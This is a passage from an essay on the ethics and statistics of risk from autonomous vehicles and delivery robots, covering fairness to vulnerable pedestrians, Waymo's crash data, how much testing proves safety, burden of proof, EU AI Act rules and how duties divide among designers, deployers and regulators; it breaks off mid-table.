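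That answer works poorly for a blind resident. She doesn't drive, so she endangers other people much less than her neighbour does, but she bears a hundred times his risk from the robots and gets only the same freedom in return as everyone else. Hansson's proposal allows for this, because an equitable system can be required to eliminate or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. A fleet that adds to the disadvantages of being blind makes the system less equitable.

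The proposal is vague about what counts as part of the system. If we count roads, hospitals and electricity, nearly everyone gains from the system, and a company could use that gain to excuse almost any risk. If we count only the robots, people who don't use them gain nothing, and we are almost back to giving each of them a veto. It helps to ask whether the system would still work if this risk were smaller. People would be just as free to run and use delivery robots if each customer paid 6 euros more for the fix. A blind resident can therefore accept a system that includes robots and still reject robots without the fix.

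### Sharing risk among road users

Carmakers face a similar question when they decide how a self-driving car should behave in an unavoidable crash. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, imagines a self-driving car that comes round a bend on a cliff road and meets a bus in its lane. If the car keeps going, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, and the bus, which carries 30 passengers, will have a 90% chance of going over the edge. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying, and the bus will almost certainly be safe. A car programmed to always put its occupant first would keep going, killing about 28 people on average.

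Berkey argues that carmakers should minimise total injuries and deaths and, as far as that allows, spread the remaining risk equally among everyone motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling reason not to. These aims usually agree, because nobody knows in advance who will be in a car and who will be in a bus. Favouring occupants would tend to move risk from richer people to poorer ones, since self-driving cars will probably be expensive at first.

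Berkey thinks that pedestrians and cyclists may be owed more than an equal share of protection. Pedestrians endanger nobody just by using the road, and cyclists endanger others only slightly, while people in cars impose serious risks for their own benefit. It may therefore be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several occupants. He doesn't defend this view in detail, and it is hard to reconcile with giving priority to reducing total harm. But the idea behind it is plausible, and it supports the blind resident's complaint that she bears most of the risk of a service she may not use.

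A defender of cars that favour their occupants could reply that these cars would still make the roads safer for everyone, so nobody has grounds for complaint. Berkey cites a survey in which most people preferred to buy a car that put its occupants first. If buyers refuse any other kind, insisting on fairness could keep safer cars off the road and leave pedestrians worse off too. Berkey agrees that we should take the unequal improvement if the only alternative is no improvement. He doubts that those are the only options, because carmakers could explain to buyers that a fair car is still much safer for them than driving themselves. He offers little evidence that this would persuade them. His opponents have the better argument if it wouldn't, but if it would, a general gain in safety doesn't justify giving most of it to the people who can pay.

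Berkey also says that once one carmaker sells cars that favour their occupants, others are probably free to follow, because holding back would no longer change how risk is distributed. This is too lenient, because a pedestrian endangered by the second company's car has the same complaint as one endangered by the first's. Companies that hold back also make it easier for a regulator to ban the practice.

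A carmaker can ask its customers to accept some of the danger their car creates, because they ride in it. Delivery robots have no occupants, so a customer waiting at home can't take on any of the risk to a blind pedestrian. Customers can only pay to reduce that risk, so 6 euros a year is a modest amount to ask of them.

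## Comparing the system with a human doing the same work

If the invented company took its robots off the pavement, couriers would probably deliver the dinners on mopeds, which also hit people. A company accused of endangering bystanders can therefore reply that its machines are at least as safe as the people who would otherwise do the work. This is the most common public standard for driverless cars, and it avoids putting a price on an injury. But what the standard requires depends on which people the machine has to match, and on whether "safe" describes how it behaves or how many people get hurt.

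### Which human driver

The average driver's crash rate is the easiest to measure, because police record crashes and transport agencies estimate how far people drive. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Matching a careful, competent driver is harder, and harder to prove, since nobody keeps separate crash statistics for such drivers.

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving held that licensing these systems is justifiable only if they can be expected to cause less harm overall than human driving, a standard it called a "positive balance of risks". It also put protecting individuals above utilitarian considerations, and said that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who aren't involved in creating them.

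Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim both to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out a draft, published in June, that requires vehicles to match a careful and competent driver and to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* explains that in October the department still had to analyse the responses and get Parliament's approval for the final text.

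The draft contains no numerical target, because British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle has met one. Assessors would look at behaviour, such as whether the vehicle anticipates hazards and obeys traffic rules. The Department for Transport expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. That inference is more reliable for people than for software. Someone who notices pedestrians at a crosswalk will almost certainly notice them elsewhere too, but Uber's test car in Tempe had no provision for people crossing outside crosswalks, and a driving examiner could easily have missed that.

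### Waymo's record

The best evidence about how machines compare with people comes from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs robotaxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

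| Crashes that injured someone | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| With a serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The data on Waymo's crashes comes from reports that American regulators require. The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The comparison includes crashes that were someone else's fault, and counts injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the car.

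Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that the US road safety regulator estimates are never reported to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the overall reduction would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The figures for serious injuries don't use the adjustment.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, reached similar results by another method in *Rise of the machines*. They read accounts of hundreds of crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer that injured somebody.

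The earlier study found only one such crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, too few to conclude much about bystanders. The rate for cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's newer figures cover more than five times as many miles, so they are much better evidence on this point, though the company did the analysis itself.

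Teoh and colleagues also found that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty. This lowers the overall injury rate, because an empty car has no occupants to injure. But it can't explain the low figure for pedestrians, who are just as vulnerable to an empty car as to an occupied one.

The comparison covers only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, which may be its most important gap for third parties. If the bus in Tallinn had stopped just short of the robot, a comparison like this would have left out the passengers who fell. Police records also leave out human drivers who cause such injuries without contact, so the comparison may still be fair, but it doesn't show whether machines cause more of these injuries than human drivers do.

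Waymo's cars haven't driven far enough for a reliable comparison of their death rate with that of human drivers. Waymo judges separately whether its cars are safe enough before it releases new software, and it doesn't claim that being safer than the average driver is sufficient.

### Why a better record might be enough

A pedestrian in Phoenix who never takes a robotaxi is probably less likely to get hurt if Waymo's cars have replaced human drivers on her street. She therefore has no reason, for her own sake, to want the human drivers back. Anyone who weighs harms against benefits will prefer the robotaxis, and so will a contractualist who considers each person's prospects. This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on her accepting a risk for other people's benefit.

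Comparing crash rates per mile assumes that the machines replace human driving. If robotaxis replaced none, every mile would add some risk, however good the cars were. Waymo is therefore wrong to argue that its service could increase crashes only if it increased total traffic by more than 80%. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, 100 robotaxi miles cause as many injury crashes as 18 human-driven miles, so they reduce harm if they replace more than 18. For pedestrian injuries the threshold is 7 miles. A taxi service can probably replace enough human driving easily, but this would be harder for a delivery robot that mostly brings people dinners they would otherwise have cooked.

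### People who were safer before

The argument also assumes that the pedestrian in Phoenix is fairly typical. Let's suppose that moped couriers making the invented company's deliveries would seriously injure four bystanders a year, and that they would endanger all 500,000 residents equally:

| | Couriers | Robots | Robots with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries a year | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Yearly risk to a blind resident or wheelchair user | 8 in a million | 200 in a million | 50 in a million |
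| Yearly risk to anyone else | 8 in a million | about 2 in a million | about 0.5 in a million |

The robots halve the number of injuries, so the company could truthfully advertise them as twice as safe as people. But a blind resident's risk is 25 times what it was, so no one can truthfully tell her that the robots are good for her. The British draft's principle about disproportionate risk would also count against the robots if it applied to pavements.

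Even the repaired robots would leave her with about six times the risk she faced from couriers. Bringing back the mopeds would remove that extra risk, but they would injure three or four more people a year. It therefore seems reasonable to allow the repaired fleet, but the company would owe her a continuing effort to reduce her risk, and it could not excuse itself from that effort by pointing out that couriers injured more people.

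Her complaint is stronger than one based only on bad luck. Any change in who drives will change who gets hit, even if it makes everybody safer. Someone injured by a robotaxi might well have got home safely in a city of human drivers. But if the robotaxis had lowered his risk along with everyone else's, he was unlucky, and that alone doesn't show that the company wronged him. A person has a much better complaint if, before anything happened, she could already expect to be worse off.

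Waymo's figures give no sign that pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists as a group are worse off. They don't show whether wheelchair users or small children have gained as much as other pedestrians, because a 93% reduction could occur even if a small group had gained nothing.

A system that causes less total harm than a human could still cause more harm to people who did nothing to bring it on themselves. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen imagines three men racing home from a party who jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can save them only by steering onto a footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she shouldn't, because the men created the danger and Sven didn't. She can see this at a glance, while a car programmed to minimise casualties would hit Sven.

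Kauppinen concludes that we must balance a lower overall risk against more unjust harm of this kind, and that the car's user should by default bear more risk than an innocent outsider. The default about users is a good rule for programmers. The added unjust harm probably doesn't outweigh the benefits of a safety record like Waymo's, because drivers rarely have to choose between victims, and preventing dozens of pedestrian injuries matters more than a few such cases.

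### Mistakes that no competent driver would make

In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. A competent human driver would have stopped after hitting her and found out where she was. Cruise's average crash rate seems irrelevant to this comparison.

The engineer Philip Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen would judge such cases one at a time. *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023) proposes asking, whenever an automated vehicle causes a crash, what an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have done to reduce the risk. There is liability for the machine's driving if it did worse than that driver would have, however few crashes the rest of the fleet has had, and none if it did as well. Koopman and Widen accept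 fleet statistics as a long-term measure of safety, but consider them a weak basis for deciding whether to put vehicles on the road now, partly because a better total can hide risks shifted onto vulnerable people.

We already don't let an employee's good record excuse a particular wrong. If a robotaxi company could use its fleet's record as an excuse, pedestrians would lose a protection they have now.

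Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American state road safety officials, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive quotes him saying that we should judge driverless cars on data from millions of miles, not on a single incident or viral video.

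Strict standards can lead to more deaths by delaying safer cars. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which modelled the choice between introducing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, introducing the slightly safer cars early prevented more harm. The Department for Transport similarly rejects a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver, partly because it would delay the safety benefits. If American regulators had kept Waymo's cars off the roads until the company could prove that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and people had driven the same miles instead, there would have been about 840 more injury crashes.

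That is a good reply to anyone who wants machines to be perfect before they are used. It is a much weaker objection to Koopman and Widen, because their test settles who is liable for a crash, not whether the whole fleet may drive. A safe company should have little to fear from liability, though the critics could say that it will make robotaxis too expensive. Research on insurance claims, which the Department for Transport also cites, found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury against Waymo than against human drivers over 25.3 million miles. At that rate, Waymo could owe the same duty as everyone else and still pay out much less per mile, unless courts awarded far more against companies than against individuals.

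Comparing the system with a human may be too lenient a test in some cases. A self-driving car with radar might detect a child in the dark whom no human driver could have seen. If it hits her because its makers ignored the radar signal, it is no defence that a person would have hit her too. We also learn more from a machine's mistake than from a person's, which is mainly evidence about that person. If one robotaxi misjudges a junction, every car with the same software may be about to do the same, so the company has to look for the fault across the fleet, even if the fleet's average safety record is excellent.

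### Whether human driving is safe enough to copy

All these comparisons treat human driving as acceptable, or at least as something we have to put up with, but that may not last. Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, argue that driving yourself will become wrong once self-driving cars are as easy to get, about as cheap, as useful and less dangerous to others. Their argument depends on the principle that you mustn't put others at significantly higher risk when an alternative works about as well and costs you about the same. They count even 5 or 10% more risk as significant. They think something close to this principle explains why drunk driving is wrong, since the driver could have taken a taxi. In future, a sober driver could likewise take a self-driving car.

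The argument is about cars that can drive anywhere without human attention. Today's robotaxis can't, so it doesn't yet imply that anybody is acting wrongly. It also seems to imply that using last year's self-driving car becomes wrong as soon as a slightly safer model comes out. The condition about cost removes most of this problem, since replacing a car is expensive, but it doesn't excuse somebody who refuses a free software update.

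If this argument is right, being safer than a human driver will count in a system's favour only for a time. Being safer than a drunk driver is already too low a standard for a robotaxi. The better comparison is with the safest alternative that costs about the same, which for the hypothetical fleet is the same robots with the fix. Without the fix, the robots impose four times the risk to save each customer 6 euros a year. How safely the human couriers drove is irrelevant to whether to install the fix.

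People don't seem to know how large the risks of human driving are, so the fact that nearly everyone accepts it doesn't show that those risks are acceptable. *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* (Suraci) reports a December 2024 survey of a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK. When asked how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, 92% guessed too low. Their average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711.

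### How much safer people want machines to be

The same survey asked people whether they would use a self-driving car, depending on how it compared with a competent and careful driver:

| Safety of the car | Would use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | about 75% |

So the standard in the British draft would satisfy only a little over a third of them. An earlier study, described in Claims Journal's *Survey* (2018), found that people would want self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. By Waymo's own figures, its vehicles have passed that level for injuries, at five to six times as safe as the average driver, but the company can't yet show this for deaths.

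People ask for a much smaller safety improvement when the question is about the country instead of themselves. In a second survey, from February 2025, Suraci found that support for the widespread introduction of self-driving cars almost doubled if they would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10%, compared with no change. TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems* reports that a 5% cut raised support from under half to nearly three quarters. The public therefore probably has no fixed idea of how much safer the cars must be.

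These answers also can't settle what is owed to bystanders. Someone deciding whether to ride in a self-driving car may reasonably compare it with her own driving. Most people rate themselves as above-average drivers, according to a 2019 study by Nees reviewed in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), so "safer than average" doesn't recommend the car to them. The same review cites a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. That makes sense, because a pedestrian can't choose who drives past her. She is exposed to all drivers, including drunk ones, so the average driver is the right baseline for judging whether self-driving cars have made her safer.

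The average human driver is the wrong standard for how a machine should treat a pedestrian who steps into the road. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, held separately for drivers and non-drivers. The sample wasn't representative, but most participants rejected the average driver as a benchmark, and they accepted the careful and competent driver only once they understood that this meant someone better than average. Most of the drivers thought that the majority of people on the road already met that standard, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so.

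## Showing that the risk is as low as claimed

So far we have assumed that the robots in our invented example seriously injure 0.2 bystanders per million km and that the fix would cut this to 0.05. A blind resident has no reason to take the company's word for either figure. If the company has to justify exposing her to a risk, it presumably has to show how large the risk is, but before launch the robots have no safety record. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and whom the company may put at risk while collecting it.

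### The rule of three

Suppose the robots drive n km without seriously injuring anyone. If the chance of an injury on each km is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. We can reject any value of p that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: with no harmful events in n trials, the rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the test, which a fleet at or above the limit would pass at most one time in 20.

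Starship's robots passed a junction in Tallinn more than 4,000 times before one ran a red light there. Even if the company had checked every earlier pass, it could have claimed only that the robots failed there less than about once in 1,300 trips.

To show a rate below 0.2 per million km, the invented fleet needs 15 million km without a serious injury, which takes all its robots 18 months. If somebody does get hurt, the company can still prove its claim, but it has to drive further:

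| Serious injuries during the test | Distance needed to show a rate below 0.2 | Distance needed to show a rate below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 million km (18 months) | 60 million km (6 years) |
| One | 24 million km (2.4 years) | 95 million km (9.5 years) |
| Two | 31 million km (3.1 years) | 126 million km (12.6 years) |

A company whose claim is exactly true will usually fail to prove it. A fleet with a true rate of 0.2 injuries per million km has only a 5% chance of driving 15 million km without an injury, and even the repaired fleet, which is four times as safe, has only a 47% chance. These distances are for the city as a whole. Half the injuries fall on the 5,000 most exposed residents, so showing that the injury rate among them is as low as claimed takes 30 million km without an injury to any of them, or 120 million for the repaired fleet.

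In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove such cars safe before release.

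Waymo's fleet has since driven 271.3 million driverless miles, close to the 275 million required if there are no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. But the cars drove those miles on public streets, so their record doesn't show that a company can collect this evidence before exposing anyone to the risk.

It takes even longer to measure a death rate than to show that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates, which run to billions of miles, rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That warning is fair, but it doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which doesn't use the bell curve. Whichever method is used, the safer a system is, the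 longer it takes to show how safe it is.

The test can be shorter if we accept less confidence in the result. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components. At that level, the hypothetical fleet would need to drive only 3.5 million km, but a fleet whose risk was exactly at the limit would pass half the time.

### Clean records that prove little

A company can easily mistake a lack of recorded harm for a lack of risk. The invented fleet has an 82% chance of driving its first million km without a serious injury, but that record would rule out only rates above 3 per million km, which is 15 times the rate the company claims. No amount of driving could prove that collisions with people never happen, as Avride promises.

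The record may also be incomplete. It may leave out people hurt without contact, like the bus passengers in Tallinn. A blind pedestrian who falls while dodging a robot may not know whose it was or where to complain.

Testing in easy conditions is another way to get a clean record. Suppose a fleet injures 0.5 people per million km in ordinary city traffic, but only 0.1 on wide pavements in daylight. Its chance of covering 15 million km without injuring anyone would be about 1 in 1,800 in ordinary traffic and 22% on the pavements. A company may start somewhere easy for sensible reasons, with no intention to cheat, but it would be wrong to apply the result to the rest of the city.

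Companies also change the software after the test. If the invented company updates its robots every month, each version drives about 830,000 km. A clean month shows only that the rate is below 3.6 per million km, which is 18 times the claimed rate. Throwing away all the earlier evidence would be too strict if an update only changed the colour of a warning light, but a new pedestrian detector could make most of that evidence irrelevant.

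How much of the old evidence still applies after a change depends on what the change does. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study this for AI agents, which are programs that use software tools to carry out tasks. They replay logged tasks under the new rules up to the first point where the agent would have acted differently. If there is no such point, the old result still holds. If the new rules would have stopped the agent, the organisation has to state the loss from stopping. If the agent would have carried on in some other way, the log doesn't record what would have happened next, so testers must find similar cases, rerun the task from a saved state or accept a wide range for the risk estimate.

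In one of their experiments, a log of 7,200 tasks wasn't enough to decide whether to approve either of two new safety checks, which refuse a risky action and let the agent try again. Rerunning only the tasks that the checks had interrupted led to the same decisions as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent. The company could similarly replay its robots' camera recordings through new software. But once the new version brakes where the old one didn't, the recording can't show whether the cyclist behind would have stopped in time. The company could rerun that moment only in simulation, because a real street, unlike a computer task, can't be restarted from a saved state.

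Calculations can be as misleading as clean records. Suppose a robot injures someone only if its camera, radar and remote supervisor all fail, and each fails once in 1,000 dangerous situations. Multiplying these rates gives one injury in a billion dangerous situations, a figure that no road test could check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against this reasoning with the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, all of which a single fire could destroy. Likewise, a power cut in the robot could disable its camera and radar and disconnect the supervisor.

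### Testing on the public

Testing the robots over 15 million km endangers the residents whom the test is meant to protect. If the company's estimate of 0.2 serious injuries per million km is correct, the test will seriously injure three people on average, and more if the estimate is too low.

Engineers can gather some evidence without exposing anyone to the risk, for example by driving robots past dummies in a closed car park or simulating millions of street crossings. However, they can only simulate what they have thought of. Before airbags became common around 1990, engineers tested them with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, airbags still injured a considerable number of people as they inflated, mostly slightly, and engineers greatly reduced these injuries only by studying real accidents.

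So a responsible company still has to gather some of its evidence on the street, and a staged release limits the harm this might do. The company might begin with 500,000 km on a few routes, with a human supervisor beside each robot. If nobody were injured and the supervisors didn't have to prevent any injuries, this stage would rule out injury rates above 6 per million km. That limit is still 30 times the claimed rate, but the stage would reveal a disastrous design before the robots were released across the whole city.

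Counting errors that are more common than injuries also gives faster results. If the robots ran a red light or nearly hit someone 100 times for every serious injury, 0.2 injuries per million km would mean 20 such errors over the same distance. The company could then test its claim in 150,000 km, less than a week of the whole fleet's driving. But the ratio of 100 is a guess until there are enough injuries to check it, and errors may injure people who can't see a robot coming much more often.

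The company should also decide in advance what will end the test. If it halts the fleet at the first serious accident, the test will probably hurt only one person, however dangerous the robots are. But this rule would also have a 53% chance of halting the repaired fleet before it completed 15 million km. Allowing two injuries before a halt would make the company less likely to halt a safe fleet, but would put the residents at greater risk.

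Without a fixed rule, the company could restart the count after every injury until it got a clean run. A fleet with a true rate of 0.2 serious injuries per million km would get one after about 95 million km and 19 serious injuries on average. If the company then published only the data from the last 15 million km, its robots would look safer than they are.

Testing in public may make bystanders research subjects. Volunteers in a medical trial normally give informed consent and can leave. A pedestrian near a test robot has neither safeguard, which is what the mother in Chandler complained about. Learner drivers also practise on public roads without asking pedestrians, and the makers of every new product learn something once people use it. But a learner has an instructor beside her and can't learn to drive any other way, whereas a company that could have found a fault in a car park has no such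 excuse for finding it on a pavement.

Since individual consent is impossible here, residents should at least get the other protections that research subjects have, such as an independent body that reviews the plan beforehand and can stop the test. European law now provides some of this protection. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in products such as machinery. The company must first agree a testing plan with a public authority, and the national rules must ensure a high level of protection for health and safety.

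### Who bears the burden of proof

Suppose the fleet seriously injures two people in its first year, as the company predicted. The company still can't prove its claim, because two injuries in 10 million km are compatible with a rate as high as 0.63. The residents can't prove the claim false either, because at the usual 5% standard they would need six injuries in a year to reject it. So the robots must come off the streets if the company has to prove that they are safe enough, but they can stay if the residents have to prove that they are too dangerous.

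Scientists usually put the burden of proof on whoever claims that an effect exists, because they are especially keen to avoid false positives. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains why this is a poor rule for safety decisions. If engineers suspect a serious defect in an aircraft engine, delaying the flight and finding nothing wrong is much better than taking off with a broken engine. Similarly, the fact that nobody has shown the robots to be dangerous may be a bad reason to allow them on the pavement, even if it is a good reason to keep the claim out of a textbook.

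The company is also in a better position to find out how large the risk is, because it has the logs and can run tests. It also chose to impose the risk. If residents had to prove danger, the company would benefit from not investigating, and the residents would have to wait for more people to get hurt before they could make their case.

However, requiring proof can amount to a ban. A small company with ten robots might need decades to collect the evidence that a large one collects in a year. Moped couriers were not required to prove their injury rate before they started work. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, ask how to trade smaller risks in the short term against larger gains later. A city that insisted on certainty would never get those gains.

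These are good objections to requiring the same proof at every stage, but they don't justify moving the burden of proof to the residents. The company should have to show more as it exposes more people. For a pilot on three streets, closed-track tests and a sound stopping rule could be enough. Before sending robots across the whole city, it should have to show that the evidence from earlier stages supports its claim and that it has looked specifically at the risk to blind residents and wheelchair users. It should also have to show more to deliver dinners than to deliver blood to hospitals, because delaying dinners does less harm.

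### Fixing the failure rate in advance

Whoever bears the burden of proof needs to know what they have to prove. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems in two stages. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. The developer then tests the system, which is certified only if the upper limit on its measured failure rate is no higher than the authority's figure. The system has to pass again after a significant update or a change in where it operates.

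Their example is a car's emergency braking system. The tester takes images in which the software correctly detects a pedestrian and makes many altered copies with glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise. For each copy, the tester records the highest confidence score the software gives any wrong answer. If these scores fit a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the curve gives an estimate of how often a wrong answer would outscore the correct one. The tester then averages the estimates over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error. The tester doesn't need access to the software's internal workings.

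The first stage of the proposal is better than the second. Setting the limit in public lets residents argue about it before anyone has a stake in a particular test result, and stops the company from choosing a limit its robots have already met. The authority could also set one limit for the city and another for the most exposed residents.

The second stage has serious problems. It starts from images that the software already gets right, so a detector that regularly misses wheelchair users in plain daylight could still do well on it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a rare but catastrophic weakness, and that the certificate doesn't cover conditions outside the agreed range. They describe their braking example as a proof of concept and haven't certified a deployed system.

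The failure rate in the example is also demanding. Levy and Perl take one failure in a billion hours from aviation. At 5 km/h, the invented robots injure someone about once in a million hours, a thousand times as often. Hoeffding's inequality, the formula for the sampling margin, would require more than 2 × 10^18 images to reduce the margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence, if each image's score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. At a million images a second, the test would take over 70,000 years. A limit a thousand times higher would need only a millionth as many images, so the method may work for less ambitious claims. It would still measure errors in images, so someone would have to work out how many of those errors injure a person.

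### Who judges under the AI Act

Levy and Perl want an authority to decide what risk is acceptable, but the AI Act leaves this open. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system after precautions "is judged to be acceptable", but doesn't say who judges it. In practice the provider largely does, since providers mostly certify their own compliance, as Levy and Perl point out. Article 9 also requires tests before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which rules out picking a threshold after seeing the results. But it sets no figure, so a provider could define a lax threshold in advance and pass.

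Legal scholars have tried to specify what makes a risk "acceptable". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach in the Commission's original draft unworkable and argued for reasonableness, cost-benefit analysis, guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people affected. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets "acceptable" partly through the British principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Either approach would help a provider that wanted to judge fairly, but the provider still would not be a good judge of its own case. An authority that heard from the residents would be a better one.

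Article 9 doesn't apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that these dates won't move automatically if technical standards are late. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

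The amendments removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 9, and delivery robots probably count as machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If the invented company launched its fleet in a European city today, it would still have to follow existing safety law, but Article 9 would not require it to show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

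## Dividing the duties among designers, deployers and organisations

Suppose the robots in this example injure twice as many people as the company claimed. The manufacturer could have fitted a better sensor, the engineers could have made the robots slow down when unsure, and the company could have kept them off the busiest streets. The remote supervisors could have stopped more robots, and the city could have asked for better evidence. Each can truthfully say that somebody else could have prevented the injuries, but a blind resident needs to know which of them had a duty to do so.

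### A duty that comes before other duties

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks base the duty of moral control on the political theorist Robert Goodin's idea that anyone with an obligation should make sure they are in a position to fulfil it. The drunk driver breaches this second-order duty as soon as he starts the engine, so he can't excuse himself later by saying that nobody has to do what they are unable to do.

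It is harder to say whose duties are at stake when the agent is a machine. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that a machine with too little control is prone to violate its own first-order obligations. But they hold that only moral agents bear moral responsibilities, and they usually assume that machines aren't moral agents. On that assumption, a delivery robot would have no duty to stop for a pedestrian.

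The first-order duty seems better assigned to the people who send the robot out. A courier on a moped can fulfil her duty not to run people over by braking when somebody steps into the road. A company that sends a robot has nobody there to brake, so it has to do everything the duty requires before the robot leaves. The duty of moral control falls on enablers because they are the last people who can act for the pedestrian's sake.

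Whether a machine has a control gap depends on what it can do and on how much control its surroundings demand. Designers, engineers and manufacturers settle what it can do, and regulators settle whether and where people may use it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add local governments, which shape the roads, and even competition agencies, which shape the markets. In the invented city, the duty might work out like this:

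| Who | What they decide | What the duty asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | How a robot detects people and what it does when unsure | Find out whom it fails to detect, and tell the company |
| Manufacturer | How each robot is built | Make sure the robots it sells match the ones it tested |
| Delivery company (the deployer) | Where, when and how many robots run | Keep to conditions that the tests covered, and hire enough supervisors |
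| Remote supervisors (the operators) | When to step in during a trip | Pay attention, and report it if they have too many robots to watch |
| City regulator | Whether the fleet may run at all | Demand evidence, including evidence about the most exposed residents |

Dividing the duties can still leave gaps. Suppose the designers know that the detector works badly at dusk, while the company sets the delivery hours. If the designers don't mention the problem and the company doesn't ask, both have done their jobs in a narrow sense, but the robots still go out at dusk. So each party also has to find out what the others are relying on it to do.

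These duties overlap, so we can't divide them into shares. If two lifeguards on the same beach see a swimmer drowning, each has a full duty to go in. Similarly, the delivery company has to check the brakes even though the manufacturer should have checked them already.

### Organisations with control gaps of their own

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks count organisations as agents, because an organisation's procedures can lead to a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose three managers must decide whether to launch the robots. The company's rule is to launch if a majority finds the sensor good enough, a majority finds the brakes sound and a majority thinks there are enough supervisors.

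| | Sensor good enough? | Brakes sound? | Enough supervisors? | Would she launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bea | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The company launches |

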